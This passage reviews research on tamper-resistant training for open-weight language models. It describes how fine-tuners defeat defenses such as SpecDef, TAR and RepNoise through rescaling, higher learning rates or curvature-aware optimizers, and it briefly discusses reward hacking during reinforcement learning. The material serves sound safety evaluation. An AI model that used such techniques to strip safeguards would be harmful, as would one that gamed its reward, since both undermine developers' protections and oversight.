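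Sophia's runs all collapsed at α = 1,000, with accuracy between 19 and 25 percent. AdaHessian did a little better at that multiplier, reaching 47 percent at its lowest learning rate, but all its runs collapsed at α = 10,000. Muon withstood larger multipliers than the others, though all its runs collapsed at α = 100,000. At α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate, Muon reached the 60 percent target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the unedited model, although the number varied greatly between runs.

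Sophia and AdaHessian track one curvature per weight, but much of the curvature that SpecDef adds lies in combinations of weights from different layers. A separate learning rate for each weight cannot correct for this, as with the rotated bowl described earlier. Newton's method uses the full Hessian, which covers these combinations, but its speed depends on how quickly the Hessian changes as the weights change. The paper argues that, under stated conditions, SpecDef often increases this rate of change too.

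A small experiment tests this with more careful tuning. The task was to separate two intertwined spirals of points. The researchers searched for each optimizer's best settings both before and after the edit, trying learning rates as low as one in a billion. After the edit, Adam's best learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0000001, and its accuracy fell from 81 to 65 percent. Accuracy fell from 80 to 65 percent with AdaHessian and from 84 to 62 percent with KFAC, which approximates the curvature in larger blocks. Newton's method scored about 62 percent both times, so its results are not evidence about the edit's effect. The experiment is better evidence of true slowing than the Llama results, because the fine-tuner could choose a new learning rate after the edit and still learned less in 1,000 epochs. However, the network had only eight units in each hidden layer.

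### An informed fine-tuner

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on their method. A fine-tuner who knows a defender has raised the curvature in this way can restore fast convergence by enlarging the model, and the resources required grow only linearly with the increase in size. A bigger multiplier helps the defender little, because the extra size needed grows only logarithmically with the multiplier.

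The researchers measured this overhead on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, after editing all its layers with a multiplier of 10 million. Restoring normal training raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That could deter a hobbyist with one graphics card, but probably not a well-funded group. The theorem gives an amount of overhead that is always enough to restore normal training, so it limits how much a defender can impose but guarantees no minimum. SpecDef does not hide its edits, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not secure against someone who recognizes them. They recommend it for preventing accidental damage to a model's safeguards.

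A companion theorem shows that, with bounded data and ordinary activation functions, a defender can raise the output's curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. The researchers conclude that any method for open-weight models that maximizes the time to convergence is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. This seems too broad, because the proofs cover high curvature from large singular values but do not show that a fine-tuner needs little compute to restore features that a defender has collapsed or to teach a model knowledge it never acquired.

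### Rescaling a filtered model

Fine-tuners can also change the weights without changing the outputs, which limits any guarantee of resistance. Suppose a developer computes a minimum relearning time from something that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the model's outputs or the information in its activations. Every rescaled version then has the same guaranteed minimum, so that minimum can't exceed the relearning time of the version that relearns fastest, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove.

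In October 2026, they applied this reasoning to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, with and without filtered training data. They rescaled the unfiltered model to make it look more resistant than the filtered one, and rescaled the filtered model to make it train faster. Each attack trained all the weights for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions, with another 100 questions held out for testing. The update counts are medians over three runs, and the accuracies are averages.

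| Model | Updates to 60% on training questions | Final training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its apparent resistance on the training questions. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once the parameterization is taken into account.

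The held-out questions support a weaker conclusion. The rescaled filtered model closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, which left it 6 points behind the unfiltered model. With 100 questions and three runs, that remaining difference could be chance or a lasting effect of the filtering. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this question set, so the two lowest scores, which are below that, may not reflect any knowledge of biology.

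The attack was also much narrower than the original study's attacks, which ran for up to 10,000 steps on biology text. It made one pass through about 1,170 multiple-choice questions, using plain gradient descent on small batches at a single learning rate. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget. They did not report what happens when a fine-tuner rescales the unfiltered model to speed up its training. If that model gains as much from rescaling as the filtered model did, the gap between them could reopen.

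## What measurements of resistant models show

SpecDef is designed to obstruct fine-tuning through high curvature. Earlier methods are supposed to work in other ways, TAR by holding the fine-tuner's loss on a high plateau, RepNoise by removing information from the activations, and sharpness-aware unlearning by smoothing the loss around the released weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack on models protected by several of these methods, then examined the models' weights and gradients to find out what slowed the training.

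### Relearning at five learning rates

The researchers used models that other groups had already trained. In each attack, they fine-tuned a model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, six at a time, for up to 510 steps, and tested it on 255 others. The table shows how many steps each model took to reach 60 percent accuracy, averaged over three runs, or its final accuracy if it never did. GradDiff is a simple unlearning method that raises the loss on hazardous text while lowering it on harmless text.

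| Defense | Accuracy before attack | Rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | not reached (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 23% | not reached (44%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
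| TAR | 29% | not reached (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, TAR seems to stop the attack. The TAR model's accuracy rose by only two points in 510 steps, while the undefended model reached 60 percent in 93 steps. At ten times that rate, the TAR model reached 60 percent in 66 steps, compared with 20 for the undefended one. TAR slowed relearning by a factor of three to seven at the four higher rates, but at the top three the delay was only about 50 steps, or 300 questions.

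The highest learning rate in the sweep lies between the two that TAR's simulated attacks used, so an unfamiliar learning rate can't fully explain the failure. Unlike the simulated attacks, those in the sweep used multiple-choice questions and raised the learning rate gradually. Qi and colleagues had found that raising the rate gradually largely defeats TAR.

GradDiff, which doesn't simulate a fine-tuner, resisted fine-tuning for about as long as TAR. Its average of 223 apparently includes one run that never reached 60 percent. Adding SAM to NPO made almost no difference except at the highest rate, where results varied a lot between runs. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, SAM helped most against attacks with only 20 samples, and the attacks here used far more.

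The three runs vary only the attack, so the table can't show how much the results would differ if each defended model were trained again. The paper calls the undefended model Llama-3.1-8B in the results but Llama-3-8B in the appendix.

### What a single learning rate hides

A test at one low learning rate can mislead because it ends too early. With Adam, the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far the weights have moved. For TAR, this product was between 0.0006 and 0.0007 when the model reached 60 percent at the three middle rates. At the lowest rate, the run ended at 0.0005, and the true distance was even shorter because the learning rate declined toward zero during the run. A longer run at the same rate might have succeeded.

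That explanation does not work for RepNoise. At the middle rates, RepNoise's resistance failed at a product of 0.0002 to 0.0003, so the run at the lowest rate should have been long enough to overcome it, but that run stalled at 47 percent.

The effect was stronger in a test of refusals, the task for which RepNoise was designed. At the lowest learning rate, the attacked RepNoise model gave harmful answers 10 percent of the time after 2,597 steps, whereas the undefended model passed 60 percent after 293. At five times that rate, the RepNoise model took 216 steps to pass 60 percent and the undefended model took 96. At thirty times the rate, they took 63 and 40. RepNoise is therefore an obstacle at low learning rates, but a fine-tuner who can choose the rate can get past it by using a higher one.

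Passing the 60 percent threshold is an imperfect sign that a model has relearned biology. The undefended model started at 48 percent, although Tamirisa and colleagues had measured about 70 percent for a nearly identical model. The undefended model then passed 60 percent after seeing about 120 questions. It probably learned more about how to answer this kind of test than about biology.

The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* is even stronger evidence of this. At the highest rate, it reached 62 percent in 126 steps, or about 760 questions. The gain must have come from test-taking skill, overlap between the training and test questions, or hazardous material that the filter missed, because the model could not have recovered knowledge that the filtering had kept out. The same model family had withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text, which is a very different kind of attack.

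### What the weights and gradients look like

SpecDef slows training by increasing the singular values of a model's weight matrices. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found no sign of this in the earlier methods. The defended models' singular values closely matched those of the undefended Llama model, and none exceeded about 15. At the start of fine-tuning, the defended models often had larger gradients than the undefended one.

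Large initial gradients fit better with a model that moves onto a plateau soon after fine-tuning begins than with one that is already on a plateau when released. In runs where models trained with RepNoise, NPO or GradDiff resisted fine-tuning, the gradient became small and the loss stopped changing. Qi and colleagues' results for TAR suggest something similar.

The singular values are weaker evidence than the gradients because they describe only the weights, while the curvature of the loss also depends on the data and on how the layers combine. The matching spectra rule out a SpecDef-like mechanism, but the researchers did not compute the Hessian for these models, so other sources of high curvature remain possible.

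### Flat directions without smaller weights

The proposed explanation is that the defenses change which directions in the weight matrices the model uses to process hazardous text. Suppose a weight matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1. It multiplies a small change in its input by 10 along the strong direction and by 0.1 along the weak one. Gradients travel back through the same matrix, so an error signal along the weak direction reaches the earlier layers 100 times smaller than an equal signal along the strong one.

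With a squared-error loss, the curvatures with respect to the matrix's input are the squares of the singular values, 100 and 0.01. The loss forms the same narrow valley as in the earlier example of a slow starting point, where the steep direction kept the learning rate too low for quick progress along the gentle one.

Suppose a defense rotates the model's internal representations so that hazardous text depends mostly on the weak direction and ordinary text on the strong one. The matrix still has singular values of 10 and 0.1, so its spectrum would look normal, but the model would learn slowly only from hazardous text. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues call this spectral alignment. It would explain why the spectra are unchanged and why some defended models remain easy to fine-tune on permitted tasks.

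### How strong is the inference?

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues relied on three indirect tests of the alignment, and describe it as the explanation most consistent with the results. Nobody measured it directly, which would require comparing how much of the signal from hazardous text passes through the weak directions before and after the defense.

In one test, researchers applied a mild version of SpecDef's rescaling, too weak to cause collapse, to seven defended models that had failed to reach 60 percent accuracy in 510 steps: RepNoise, RMU, TAR, GradDiff, NPO, NPO with SAM, and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. After the rescaling, six of them reached 60 percent in an average of 23 to 196 steps, depending on the model. TAR's runs ended after an average of 70 steps at 51 percent accuracy, and at least one of them collapsed. The researchers conclude that sharpening the curvature destroys a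 fragile flatness.

A simpler explanation is that the rescaling made the steps effectively larger. It also helped the undefended model, which took 20 steps instead of 100. The results before rescaling closely match those at the lowest learning rate in the sweep, so the test presumably used that rate. Raising the rate tenfold without rescaling works about as well or better. RepNoise took 26 steps after rescaling and 30 at the higher rate, while NPO took 73 and 40, and GradDiff took 196 and 70. The test confirms that the resistance is fragile, but the result would probably have been the same with or without alignment.

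The second test used optimizers that estimate curvature. At its lowest learning rate, Sophia brought all six defended models to 60 percent accuracy in 36 to 86 steps, compared with 26 for the undefended model. AdaHessian overcame RepNoise and RMU at the same nominal learning rate at which Adam had failed, as a flatness explanation would predict. But TAR collapsed in every AdaHessian run, with accuracy no higher than 28 percent, so the explanation may fit TAR less well than the other defenses.

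Muon was mostly ineffective against the defended models. The researchers take this as evidence that ordinary poor conditioning, which Muon handles well, does not explain the resistance. That inference is doubtful because Muon also worked poorly on the undefended model, which reached 60 percent reliably at only one of the three learning rates tested.

The third test checked for noisy gradients. If a defense worked by making the gradients from different examples point in different directions, averaging over more examples should help the fine-tuner. For most of the defenses, averaging made little difference. For the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, it let an attack pass 60 percent in about 200 steps, at a learning rate where 510 steps had not been enough. The researchers suggest that filtering may obscure the gradients. However, if a step here means one update of the weights, the successful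 run also used about ten times as many examples in total, which might have been enough on its own.

The tests provide strong evidence that these defenses do not work by enlarging the weights, and moderate evidence that some of them lead fine-tuning into flat regions of the loss landscape. The evidence that singular-vector alignment creates the flatness is weak. The tests also cover only some of the methods. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues left out SEAM and CTRAP, partly because no public models were available, and did not examine SOPHON, Booster or BECON.

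### Tests by other groups

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that results depend heavily on the details of the test. Tamirisa and colleagues had concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the attacks they considered. Qi and colleagues found that shuffling the data differently could defeat TAR, and that running the same attack with a different implementation of the training software could sharply change the outcome. They tested both RepNoise and TAR, and some of their results contradicted the original claims of durability.

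The obvious remedy is to try many settings and report the worst outcome, as Hossain and colleagues did in *TamperBench* with 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. The attacks included several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmless text, and one method that changes a model's internal representations but not its weights. A language model graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

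For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general accuracy. Without this limit, the search would sometimes have picked a broken model. In one case, the highest harmfulness score came from a version of Qwen3-8B whose general accuracy had fallen from 59 to 18 percent.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only TAR lowered the worst score noticeably, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But TAR also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Before any attack, the TAR model answered 18 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Grading that ignored the format of the answers raised TAR's figure to only 24 percent.

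TAR looks better on average than in the worst case. A second automatic grader gave TAR an average harmfulness score of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. A fine-tuner might therefore have to search longer for an attack that works, which gives some protection against people who try only once or twice.

Hossain and colleagues also trained new defended models using settings from the original papers. After malicious attacks, the average harmfulness of models trained with Booster was within 0.04 of the undefended level for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Targeted Vaccine reduced general accuracy on the Llama models from around 40 percent to under 10 percent, but average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70. The researchers note that Targeted Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after further fine-tuning, so its models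 may never have been meant for use straight after release.

These defenses did better against weaker attacks, which several of them were designed to resist. When an attack had at most 64 steps and only 2 percent of the data was harmful, a carefully tuned Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and of a second TAR implementation ended with a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher. A method that is nearly useless once the weights are public might still give real protection to a fine-tuning service that limits training length and screens the data.

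*TamperBench* measures refusals, not hazardous knowledge, so it provides little evidence about methods meant to remove knowledge. Most of the models it tests have eight billion weights or fewer. In smaller searches, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

### How often developers run such tests

Very few developers report doing anything like this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included results on adversarial fine-tuning, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. The documentation for five image and video generators, singled out in the review for their use in deepfakes, mentioned neither. Developers may have run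 tests without publishing them, and the review does not cover later releases. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) had also found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models comprehensively test what their models can do without safeguards.

Part of the reason is the amount of computing required. The *TamperBench* protocol requires 40 trials for each of eight fine-tuning attacks, or 320 fine-tuning runs per model and 6,720 for all 21 models. The researchers did not search for better settings for the ninth attack, because each of its runs took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. For the larger models, they reduced the search to 30 trials and one or two attacks.

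According to the review, exhaustive testing is computationally prohibitive. Fine-tuning attacks can vary in data, learning rate, length and algorithm, and researchers do not yet know which combinations a good test needs. An evaluator also has to look for every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one.

### Outside the tests

Obstructing gradients does not protect against interventions that use no gradients. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that such interventions can restore harmful behavior in defended models.

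None of the studies discussed so far applied these methods to reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to earn reward during reinforcement learning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues name it as a possible use, since the developer would control the training and would not want to defeat the defense, but they did not test it. Token Buncher comes closest because it resists reinforcement learning, though its simulated attackers deliberately rewarded harmful answers.

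Reward hacking could be harder to obstruct selectively than the behaviors in these experiments. The unintended shortcut and the intended solution are responses to the same prompts and can earn the same reward, so the defender has no separate set of harmful requests to train against. In the linear analysis of model immunization, two tasks with the same inputs also have the same curvature, so changing the curvature to slow learning of one would also slow learning of the other.
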